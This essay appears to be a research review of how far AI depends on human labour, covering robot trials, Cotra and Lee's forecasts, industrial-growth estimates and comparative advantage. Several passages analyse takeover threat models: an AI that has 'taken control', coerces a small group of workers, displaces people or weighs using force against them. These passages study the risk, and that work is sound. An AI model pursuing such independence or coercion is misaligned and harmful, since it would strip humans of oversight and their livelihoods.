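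Suppose 100 robots each work 16 hours a day at half human speed. Together they do 800 human hours of work, as much as 100 people on eight-hour shifts. If they overheat or need help so often that they work only four hours a day on their own, they replace 25 people. O'Shei thinks most deployments fall short on hours, because the time a robot is switched on includes resets, cooling breaks and help from operators.

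One of the longer trials took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure tested its robots for eleven months. Fortune (2025) found that until March 2025 a Figure robot there had worked only outside production hours. By the end of the trial, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding. Figure aimed for the robots to place all three parts in a cycle correctly more than 99% of the time and to need no human intervention during a shift. Assembly Magazine notes that the company didn't publish its results against those targets.

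Figure's totals of 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours imply an average of about 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds. The plant required a full cycle to take no more than 84 seconds. The robots may have met this limit and spent the remaining time waiting for the line, so the average doesn't show that they were too slow. In August 2026, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reported that people still worked faster than robots in car plants.

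An AGIBOT robot made fewer errors on a narrower job. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that it completed 2,283 tasks without a mistake at a tablet factory in Nanchang. The company says each operation took 18 to 20 seconds. At that speed, doing the tasks one at a time would have taken more than eleven hours, so the robot presumably handled some products in parallel to finish in eight. It could still make rare errors. By a standard rule of thumb, its true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ 2,283, or about 0.13%, and a rate near that limit would mean about three errors in a typical shift.

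The Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its robots' success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% by July, using software trained on 100,000 hours of real-world robot data (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). For a robot that attempts one task a minute, this improvement would cut the failures in an eight-hour shift from about 47 to about 10. This fast progress supports Cotra's emphasis on software if the hardware stayed the same. A robot that failed ten times a shift would still need a person nearby. When Xiaomi ran two humanoids through a full shift of sorting parts in November, it reported no malfunctions but declined to say how many parts they had sorted.

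Robots had more trouble in less predictable places. In the same month, AGIBOT put six humanoids to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, reports that four of them finished and that the six completed 1,730 tasks in total, or 12 to 18 an hour per robot, depending on how long the other two lasted. One robot couldn't stock shelves. Another couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store. That looks like a failure of the "brain", since the robot could still walk. At BMW, by contrast, the part that failed most often was the forearm, where Figure had to fit motors and wiring into a tight space that was hard to cool.

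Robots have also started working on the power grid, which matters more to an AI than tablets or groceries. Burleigh mentions a robot that repaired power lines in the Wuhan area in 2022 and humanoids that have taken over inspections at a power facility in Guangzhou. Inspection is easier than repair, because a robot that finds a cracked insulator doesn't have to replace it.

### What an hour of robot work costs

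A robot's purchase price says little without its working life. The cost of replacing one hour of human work is roughly

(price + repairs + energy) ÷ (hours worked over its life × output relative to a person).

AGIBOT took in close to $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 for each robot, or less if some of the money came from other products and services. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) puts advanced humanoids at three times the price of entry-level ones.

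The purchase price alone of a $31,000 robot working at half human speed would come to about $50 for each human hour replaced if the robot wore out after 1,250 hours, the runtime that Figure reported at BMW, or about $6 if it lasted 10,000 hours. Figure retired its robots because a newer model was ready, so 1,250 hours isn't a measured lifespan. Repairs could wipe out much of the gain. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears down. At half speed, a $500 repair after every 100 hours of work would add $10 to the cost of each human hour replaced.

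An AI without people would face the same problem, measured in labour instead of dollars, because its robots would have to repair each other. If each robot broke down after 100 hours of work and took another robot five hours to fix, repairs would take 5% of the fleet's working time. If each robot broke down after 40 hours and took 20 to fix, repairs would take half. If repairs took as long as the robots worked between breakdowns, the fleet would have no time for other work. Making the spare parts would take additional labour.

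Robot makers have begun to test endurance. Figure's newest robot walked on a treadmill for nine days in October 2026 and took 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). A cable powered the robot, so the test covered its legs but not its battery, and walking doesn't strain the hands. Batteries may be improving too. eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* (2026) reports an eight-hour runtime for an AGIBOT model introduced in July, compared with the hour or two in Lee's example.

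### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

Lee's doubts come partly from watching simpler machines spread more slowly than he expected. He recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's driverless-car software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. The technology now works. Waymo was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). But it has only about 4,000 vehicles. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

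Waymo's cars still rely on people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that the cars completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, and that the September total was up 50% on a year earlier. Between July and September they stopped for help from a remote team 161,824 times, which is about four stops for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles or so. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so over those two quarters, at least, the need for remote help grew as fast as the driving. Some of that help is advice, which a better AI might provide, but the cars also need someone to clean them and change their tyres.

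Starship's delivery robots are even simpler. Lee describes them as boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. He saw them at a university in Virginia around 2020 and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suggests a mix of unreliable robots, repair work and thin profits.

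In June 2026, Starship decided to leave more than 60 campuses and move its fleet of 1,200 robots to cities, King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. Stenlund (2026), in *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, quotes the company's claim that after twelve years of development it is close to delivering for less than £1 a trip. During a trial in Sheffield, passers-by covered the robots in graffiti, pulled off their flags and blocked them with traffic cones, according to *Uklonjeni roboti za dostavu nakon završetka pilot-projekta* (2026). Starship ended the trial but said it did so for commercial reasons and that vandalism played no part.

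These cases are better evidence of how fast companies will deploy robots than of how fast an AI could. Waymo needed permission from California's regulators to expand, and Starship needed customers who would pay for delivery. An AI that had taken control would need neither, and with no people left, nobody would obstruct its vehicles. It would still have to build the vehicles, deal with the rare situations the software can't handle, and keep everything in repair. But while people remain in charge, the commercial delays still apply, because companies have to deploy the robots before an AI can take them over.

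### The last 1%

Lee expects specialised machines working with people to outperform humanoid robots for a long time. He argues that for most factory tasks, a company can already buy a simpler robot that does 90% of the job and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. A person does the rest, such as carrying the box of parts over to the robot. As the machines improve, they might do 95% or 99% of the job, and the company would hire people for the rest and expand the whole system.

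Companies have a financial reason to stop short of full automation. If machines do 95% of each job, one worker can support 20 times as much output as before. At 99%, it is 100 times as much, so a factory that once employed 1,000 people might need only 10. If those ten earn $60,000 each, replacing them would save at most $600,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of a robot versatile enough to do all their odd jobs. But an AI that had lost its human workers might be unable to run the factory at all without another way to do those ten jobs.

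So companies could automate nearly everything and still leave an AI dependent on people. But this prediction assumes that companies automate only what is profitable, so it wouldn't hold for an AI that put independence before cost. Cheaper general-purpose robots would weaken the argument even for companies. If a maker can sell the same model to hotels, warehouses and power stations, no single buyer has to pay for all of its development.

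Lee says he would take rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even with mediocre models, as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made very few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. The shipments of 2026 count against him by the first of these tests. But he would also look for falling costs, easier repairs and humanoids making up a growing share of the workforce, and a robot that performs in a theme park is weak evidence of that. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress too, as long as they took over more of the work of making chips and power.

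The tablet factory in Nanchang could become a good test of Lee's case. LeiTech, a Chinese technology site, reported in July 2026 that the factory's first AGIBOT robot had taken four months to join the production line and the second only a week. Four were running, and the factory planned to install nearly 1,000. Lee's case will look much weaker if the factory installs that many and no longer needs people to fetch parts and clear faults, but if every row of robots still has a technician beside it, the factory will look much as he predicted.

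## How many people AI would still need, and how fast that number could fall

Even with a technician beside every row of robots, the Nanchang factory would need far fewer people than an ordinary one. An AI could likewise come to depend on people much less without becoming independent of them. Two numbers measure that dependence: the share of output that would be lost if people stopped working, and how many people it would take to prevent that loss. The second can be small even when the first is 100%, as with an AI that needs a crew of only 1,000 but would shut down without them.

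### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's scale measures the loss of output. In Planned Obsolescence, she asks how far a sector's output would fall if nobody could work in it any more. So far the answer has always been 100%, because a combine harvester doesn't bring in the wheat by itself. She then marks three thresholds:

- *Adequacy*: machines alone can produce something, however little.
- *Parity*: losing the machines would cut output more than losing the people.
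- *Supremacy*: removing the people would raise output.

The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because most output requires both. Cotra thinks farmers who gave up their machinery would probably lose well over 90% of their yields, but the machinery would produce nothing without the farmers. The table shows an imaginary farm that produces 100 tonnes a year with people and machines together.

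| Stage | Machines alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | 8 tonnes | 100% | 92% |
| Adequacy | 5 tonnes | 8 tonnes | 95% | 92% |
| Parity | 10 tonnes | 8 tonnes | 90% | 92% |
| Supremacy | 105 tonnes | 8 tonnes | −5% | 92% |

The farm reaches parity once its machines alone could produce more than its people alone. It would still be far from independent, because it would lose 90% of its crop without people. When Cotra forecasts the "full automation" of AI research, she requires the loss without people to be less than 25%, a stricter threshold that she admits is arbitrary.

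The two losses can also add up to less than 100% when people and machines can do each other's work. If a translation agency's staff could handle 80% of its orders without software, and the software could handle 80% without staff, losing either would reduce the number of orders the agency could handle by only 20%.

### AI research in late 2026

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production includes the chips, fabs, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

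Writing in 2026, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that without any human researchers, AI agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been totally shocked if tens of thousands of agents writing dreadful code could push the field forward a little over several years. Nobody is likely to notice when research first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

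Evidence from the AI companies suggests that people still matter a great deal. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This figure doesn't measure how much the lab depends on people, because it includes a change whether a person wrote half of it or only told the AI what to fix, and the other 12% of changes might soon stop too if nobody chose the projects.

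A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have sped up the work between the two statements, or it may help a lot with particular steps while the slowest step still limits the whole process.

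*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They do better at checking training runs, but fail 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. If a project needed five of the two-to-four-hour tasks in a row and the failures were independent, agents would complete all five on the first attempt about 2% of the time. They could try again, but only if they noticed that something had gone wrong.

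It may be hard to notice when AI reaches adequacy. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) answer "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch tested whether AI models could discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. Cotra's definition of adequacy requires only more than zero progress, so this is some evidence for it. But people chose the problem and kept the experiment running.

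Epoch AI also tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 of its tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grading the results by the standard it expects of its staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the two leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). By November, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

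A score of 82% doesn't mean 82% of the job is done, because an article that misses the main finding may need a complete rewrite. Epoch's work also differs from building AI models. Still, the gap is closing quickly, at least for the best model.

All this puts AI research somewhere near adequacy, and it would suffer a heavy loss if the people left. It is harder to tell whether it has reached parity, because that depends on how much slower the researchers would be without their agents. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, so their employers presumably think they would lose a lot without the agents.

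### How many people AI production needs

AI production is much further behind, because without people the output of new chips would fall to zero.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's population of AIs takes tens of millions of people, though she stresses that she doesn't know the real number. Lee didn't dispute the guess when they discussed it. Even 80 million would be only about 1% of the people alive, so if she is right, AI already doesn't directly need the other 99%. But it needs many of them indirectly, because fab technicians need food and medical care, and AI companies need customers to pay for the chips. An AI that had taken control could do without the customers, but it would still need the farmers who feed its technicians.

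She wants a map of the supply chain partly to track this number as it shrinks. She thinks a milestone short of zero may matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. If an AI that most of humanity opposed needed a million people, it would have great trouble finding them. Once it needs only hundreds or a few thousand, a small group helping willingly or under coercion might be enough.

Cotra imagines an AI civilisation with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who do the remaining odd jobs in almost fully automated factories. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps millions or perhaps hundreds of millions, mainly because the jobs machines can't finish are so widely scattered.

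A rough calculation shows what his view requires. Suppose an AI's supply chain has 50,000 sites and each needs one person on hand day and night. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends and holidays, so the total is about 250,000. That total could fall to a few thousand only if most sites could wait for a travelling repair crew, and it could reach millions only if each site needed several posts or there were many more sites. Nobody has published a map of these sites that would settle the number.

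Lee also doubts that the number of people needed would stay in the thousands for long. If an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. On this reasoning, robots good enough to cut the number from millions to thousands may soon cut it to zero.

### When AI directs human hands

The number of people AI needs could fall a long way before robots work well. Cotra describes people with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything a person can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it. Even then, he thinks a society run this way would need tens of millions of workers.

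Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how much this arrangement could raise output in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they describe as rough. They multiply three factors:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Organisations become about three times as productive, which is the lead that top firms have over average ones.
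- The number of manual workers doubles as people whose office jobs have gone to AI take up manual work.

The product is 12, which they round to about ten. Only the first two factors raise output per person, together by about six times. If 30 million people sustain AI today, a sixfold gain would let 5 million do the same work without any new robots.

The true gain could well be smaller. Top firms probably owe part of their lead to better workers, so the first two factors overlap, and part to newer machines, which an earpiece can't supply. A welder who works twice as fast also needs twice as much steel. But the gain could also be larger, because the estimate is based on today's best people and firms, and a very capable AI might direct the work better than any of them.

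If AI directed the work, that would also change who the remaining workers are. Suppose an AI needs 4,000 specialists and only 5,000 exist. If 1,001 of them refuse to work, it is short of staff, and training replacements may take years. Now suppose it needs 4 million people for simple work that 4 billion could do. A boycott would fail if one person in a thousand broke it. The AI depends on a thousand times as many people in the second case, but each has much less leverage, because they can withhold the labor it needs only by acting together, and 4 billion people are very hard to unite.

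Unskilled workers regain some of that leverage when their replacements are far away. If the only people near a remote mine walk out, production stops until others arrive, though that may take days instead of years. Experts keep their leverage as long as the AI lacks their tacit knowledge, because the AI can't tell a novice how to fix a machine it doesn't understand.

### How fast machines could build more machines

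Even once robots can do the remaining work, enough of them still have to be built. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could happen quickly, because robots can work in the factories that make robots. They estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it, the first doublings of the robot stock would take about a year each, although they end their appendix with a more cautious "few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

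Their preferred method compares what a factory produces with what it cost to build. If a $1 billion factory makes $1 billion worth of new factory equipment a year, it can pay for a second factory like it in a year. American manufacturing used physical capital worth about 2.1 times the value it added in 2022, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI managers to get two to four times as much output from the same machines.

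Wear and consumption also matter. Let *v* be the value of the capital, measured in years of output, and *s* the share of output that goes into new capital. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, then every year the capital grows by a factor of

1 + *s*/*v* − 0.05,

and its doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of that factor. With all output reinvested and capital worth three years of output, the factor is 1 + 0.333 − 0.05 = 1.283, and the doubling time is 2.8 years. With capital worth one year of output, the factor is 1.95, and capital doubles in about a year.

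| Capital, in years of output | All output reinvested | Half reinvested | One-fifth reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 14 years |
| 3 | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 42 years |

The slowest case resembles the present economy, in which people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and output takes decades to double. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, explains why in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Building many more factories today would be pointless, because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could also produce their workers, owners would have a reason to reinvest far more.

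Binder replaces the single number *v* with detailed data on American industry. The US government's *input-output tables* for 2017 list what each of 402 industries bought from all the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace human workers, and then uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow in balance. (Balance matters because a robot factory without a new power station to supply it stands idle.)

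The estimated doubling time is roughly a year. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes it, since they are a small part of total output. If half of all output went to people instead of growth, the doubling time would be 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology, which makes the estimate cautious in one respect. But the calculation also assumes AI that can already do people's cognitive work and, given suitable machines, their physical work, so it can't show whether Lee is right about robots' bodies.

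Whether a robot pays for itself depends on that assumption. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot which replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at half human speed and wore out after 1,250 hours, it would save only $18,750 over its life, less than its purchase price.

### Ores, energy, permits and building time

Scarce materials slow this growth less than one might expect. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after output has grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Averages can hide a shortage of a rare element that has no substitute, although a growing economy would have strong reasons to look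 for one.

Energy is more of a problem at the start, because power stations need a lot of capital and doubling the large existing stock means building many more. In Binder's model of the transition, which begins with today's factories, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two the second. Total production also takes several years to double the first time.

Construction time lengthens the doubling time in the simple case above. If capital is worth one year of output and every new factory takes an extra year to come into use, the doubling time rises from one year to 1.5 years. With two extra years, it rises to 1.9. In Binder's fuller calculation, which includes construction delays, the doubling time also stays well under two years.

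A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or as little as six to nine, but two years or more in most Western countries, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Converting an existing American car plant can take only six to ten months.

Permits are part of the delay, and governments could refuse them altogether. Binder replies that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and that if the United States held back, China would gain a much larger industrial base. That is a good argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one about speed, because every country could be somewhat slow. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

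Parts could also run short. Denain and Rivière found that the first component to limit robot production would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots, so these numbers describe the stage before Binder's growth begins.

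Tasks that only people can do would eventually limit growth too. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. If production doubled every year, this would take a little over four years, by which time Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks. But during those years the economy would need as many workers as before, even though they did only a twentieth of the tasks. Fast growth can therefore keep the number of people an AI needs from falling, unless the AI chooses to stay small.

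### The forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will stop needing people often predict different milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only research. So does the main forecast in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Cotra and Lee forecast self-sufficient AI, which also has to mine, build and repair.

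| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| METR | 99% of AI research is automated | Around 2032 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within five years, more likely than not within ten |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within twenty years, median of fifty, 10–20% never |

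The AI Futures Project had previously been much less sure. Even the author who expected AI researchers soonest had given only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. The group's main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That seems to conflict with Google's finding in October, though labs may differ. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

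Cotra expects that such AI researchers would bring self-sufficiency closer. In her sequence, AI reaches adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn new skills, including manual ones, from far less data than present systems need. Production would then depend mostly on deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

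Lee could accept the 2027 forecast without changing his own. Cotra recalls him writing that AI might well have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but lack the bodies. After the first working prototype of a robot with human abilities, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap enough to use and easy to repair.

That is close to what the growth calculations imply. By 2025, the world's factories had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes ten doublings, or about ten years at one doubling a year. But Cotra thinks millions of robots might be enough for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Going from 100,000 to 5 million takes fewer than six doublings, so her ten-year forecast could come true if a good enough robot arrived by about 2030. It could also come true without many robots, if AI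 invented the microscopic machines she speculates about. Their disagreement about dates is thus largely about when a durable, skilful robot will exist and how many an AI would need.

People may not be able to tell when the milestone arrives. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research and robots are common, but people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how hard those workers would be to replace.

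## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it leaves open

The best-known economic reply to the argument is that people would still have work even if AI became better than them at everything, because a partner who is worse at every task is still worth trading with. This principle is called comparative advantage, and Econlib credits the English economist David Ricardo with first formalising it in 1817.

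### A machine and a cook

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or cook 50 meals in an hour of machine time, while a person can produce 1 design or cook 5 meals in an hour. The AI is faster at both tasks, but it is 100 times as fast at designing and only 10 times as fast at cooking.

| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 designs |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 designs |

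The AI gives up 2 designs for every meal it cooks. The person gives up only a fifth of a design, so both gain if they trade at any rate between those two amounts. At 1 design per meal, the person cooks for an hour and gets 5 designs, instead of the 1 they could have made alone in that time. The AI gives up 5 designs for the 5 meals, when cooking them itself would have meant giving up 10.

Improving the AI doesn't necessarily eliminate this gain. If the AI became ten times as fast at both tasks, it would still give up 2 designs for each meal it made, so it would still do better to trade fewer than 2 designs for a meal.

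### Smith's condition and his exception

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied comparative advantage to a world in which AI is better than people at every job. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job.

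Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that abundant AI would make society richer, and that a richer society would spend more on whatever AI does best, raising the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else.

The argument requires that something limit the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of compute would do this, since human brains and muscles don't use any. Energy and land don't meet the condition because people need them too. Smith therefore makes an exception for a world in which owners can turn energy directly into more compute, because they could then outbid everyone else for energy. He compares this to the Colorado River, where farming companies use most of the water and households sometimes run short.

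Many readers missed the condition. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, Smith stressed that he had said good jobs for everyone were possible, not certain. He now describes the post as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land people need to live.

A natural limit might make such a law unnecessary. Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, as a sign that turning energy into compute is hard. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a set of emails from March 2024, Steve Newman asked why someone who cared only about wealth would feed people instead of building more chip factories. He suggested that if the newest kind of factory became too expensive, companies could keep building the previous kind. Smith agreed, and said that the long-run answer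 depended on technology.

In the end, both accepted that people would be all right if nature limited AI, if governments limited the energy going to data centres, or if everyone received a share of the income from natural resources. If none of these happened and AI could replace every human skill, a potentially large part of the population would fall into poverty. Newman doubts that any natural limit will last, and the growth estimates support him. Compute is scarce in any given year, but it needn't stay scarce for decades if the number of factories and machines can double every year or two.

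### When a person's upkeep is worth more than their work

An hour of the person's cooking saves the AI a tenth of a machine-hour. If the land, energy and materials that keep the person alive for that hour could instead run machines for three hours, an AI that was free to take them could produce 300 designs. It would gain at most 9 by trading, because it would get meals worth 10 designs and would have to give the person at least the 1 design they could have made alone. People also need food and shelter when they aren't working, so for each hour of work, someone who works eight hours a day uses resources that could run machines for nine.

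Under Smith's condition, the three becomes a zero. If the AI can't get any more machines, it has no use for the person's energy and land to run them, so trading with the person is its best option. Much of the dispute between Smith and his critics is about how large this number will be, and for how long.

The AI could displace the cook without stealing anything. If a landlord owns the land where the cook lives, the landlord could legally evict the cook and would have a reason to, since machines could pay up to 300 designs an hour for what the cook uses and the cook earns at most 10.

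If the AI did have to use force, its chances of success would matter. If it would lose only the trade by failing, trying would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 3%, since 3% of 300 is 9. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which the AI is so much more efficient that it would try with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure ignores the trade it would lose. Including it raises the required chance to about one in 1,000, which is still very low. But if the AI would also lose 3,000 designs to retaliation after a failed attempt, then in the cooking example it would need a better than 91% chance. The essay concludes that people who already have protection can expect the AI to trade with them, but that trade gives no extra security to people who don't.

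### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem guarantees that two parties can do at least as well by trading as they would on their own. This comparison assumes that each party continues to exist, can keep what it owns and can refuse a bad offer.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this by altering Ricardo's example, in which England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, giving each country the work that suited it best would still be efficient, but how the Portuguese lived would depend entirely on what the dictator wanted.

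Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic too. In his example, two countries trade hot dogs and buns, which cuts the work one needs from 26 hours to 25 and the other from 50 to 45. But he objects that the calculation doesn't rule out the stronger country taking the weaker one's land, if the land is worth more to it than the trade. He cites the European conquest of the Americas as an example.

*Comparative advantage and AI* goes further and claims that Europeans "didn't trade much with Native Americans". A commenter corrected this, pointing to the large trade in furs and deerskins and to wampum, Native American shell beads that were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. But the correction makes the example more worrying, because Native Americans traded with Europeans for generations and still lost most of their land.

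Another commenter argued that trade is usually prevented by a failure to coordinate, not a difference in power. People would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood if mosquitoes could promise to stop biting, and this might cost less than wiping them out. That may be right, but the mosquitoes would be getting blood in return for not doing harm. The example shows how a weak party might profit from being a nuisance, and has little to do with the value of its work.

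Trade also has to take little time to arrange. If the AI pays the cook as little as possible, it saves a little over five minutes of machine time, so the deal is worthless if the AI spends longer than that explaining the order and checking the food. If the machine became ten times as fast at both tasks, the cook's hour would save it only 36 seconds, and a check that still took a minute would use more time than the cook saved. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman adds that mistakes can do more harm than wasting time, and that few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate. One reader replied that the AI surgeon might be too expensive, because its owners could earn so much more by using it for research. This is a fair answer for patients, but if the AI's time is that valuable, having it supervise people is also more expensive.

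The theorem also assumes that each side wants what the other can make. An AI with no human customers would have no use for meals. People could still cook for each other, as they do now, if they kept their farms and kitchens.

### Wages and the number of jobs

In 2015, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues called it "nonsensical" to suggest that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything. *Learning more from horse employment history* (2025) quotes their conclusion that most workers will probably still have useful tasks. Mokyr and his colleagues are right about comparative advantage, because whoever is relatively better at designing must be relatively worse at cooking. But useful tasks don't necessarily pay enough to live on.

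The cook's pay could be anywhere between 1 and 10 designs an hour. Suppose many AIs and people trade in a competitive market. If people can't cook all the meals buyers want, machines cook the rest, and the price of a meal settles at the machines' cost of 2 designs. The cook then earns 10 designs an hour and gets the whole gain from trade. But if 10,000 people can cook 50,000 meals an hour and buyers want only 40,000, 2,000 people have to make designs instead, at 1 an hour. They would cook for slightly more than that, so competition pushes every cook's pay down to about 1 design an hour.

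Comparative advantage holds in both cases. If keeping a person alive takes 4 designs for each hour they work, people can live on their wages in the first case but would starve in the second. A single AI that owned every machine could push wages down even when cooks were scarce.

Economists who study automation use models with the same structure, with people and machines in place of the two countries and tasks in place of the goods, as Susskind explains in *What will remain for people to do*. Even when machines are better at every task, some tasks may still go to people because leaving people idle would be wasteful. Susskind defends this result but notes that it does not determine how much work there will be or whether the pay will be enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) adds that it doesn't determine how workers and the owners of the machines will divide the gains.

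The textbook version doesn't prove that everyone will have a job either, because it assumes full employment. An employer who must pay at least 4 designs an hour, whether by law or because workers would otherwise starve, won't hire anyone whose work is worth 1 design an hour.

### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief used horses to warn of what technology might do to workers. For a long time, though, new machines increased the demand for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how railways displaced the coaches that competed with them directly. Daily coach services between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways also needed horse-drawn carts to take goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

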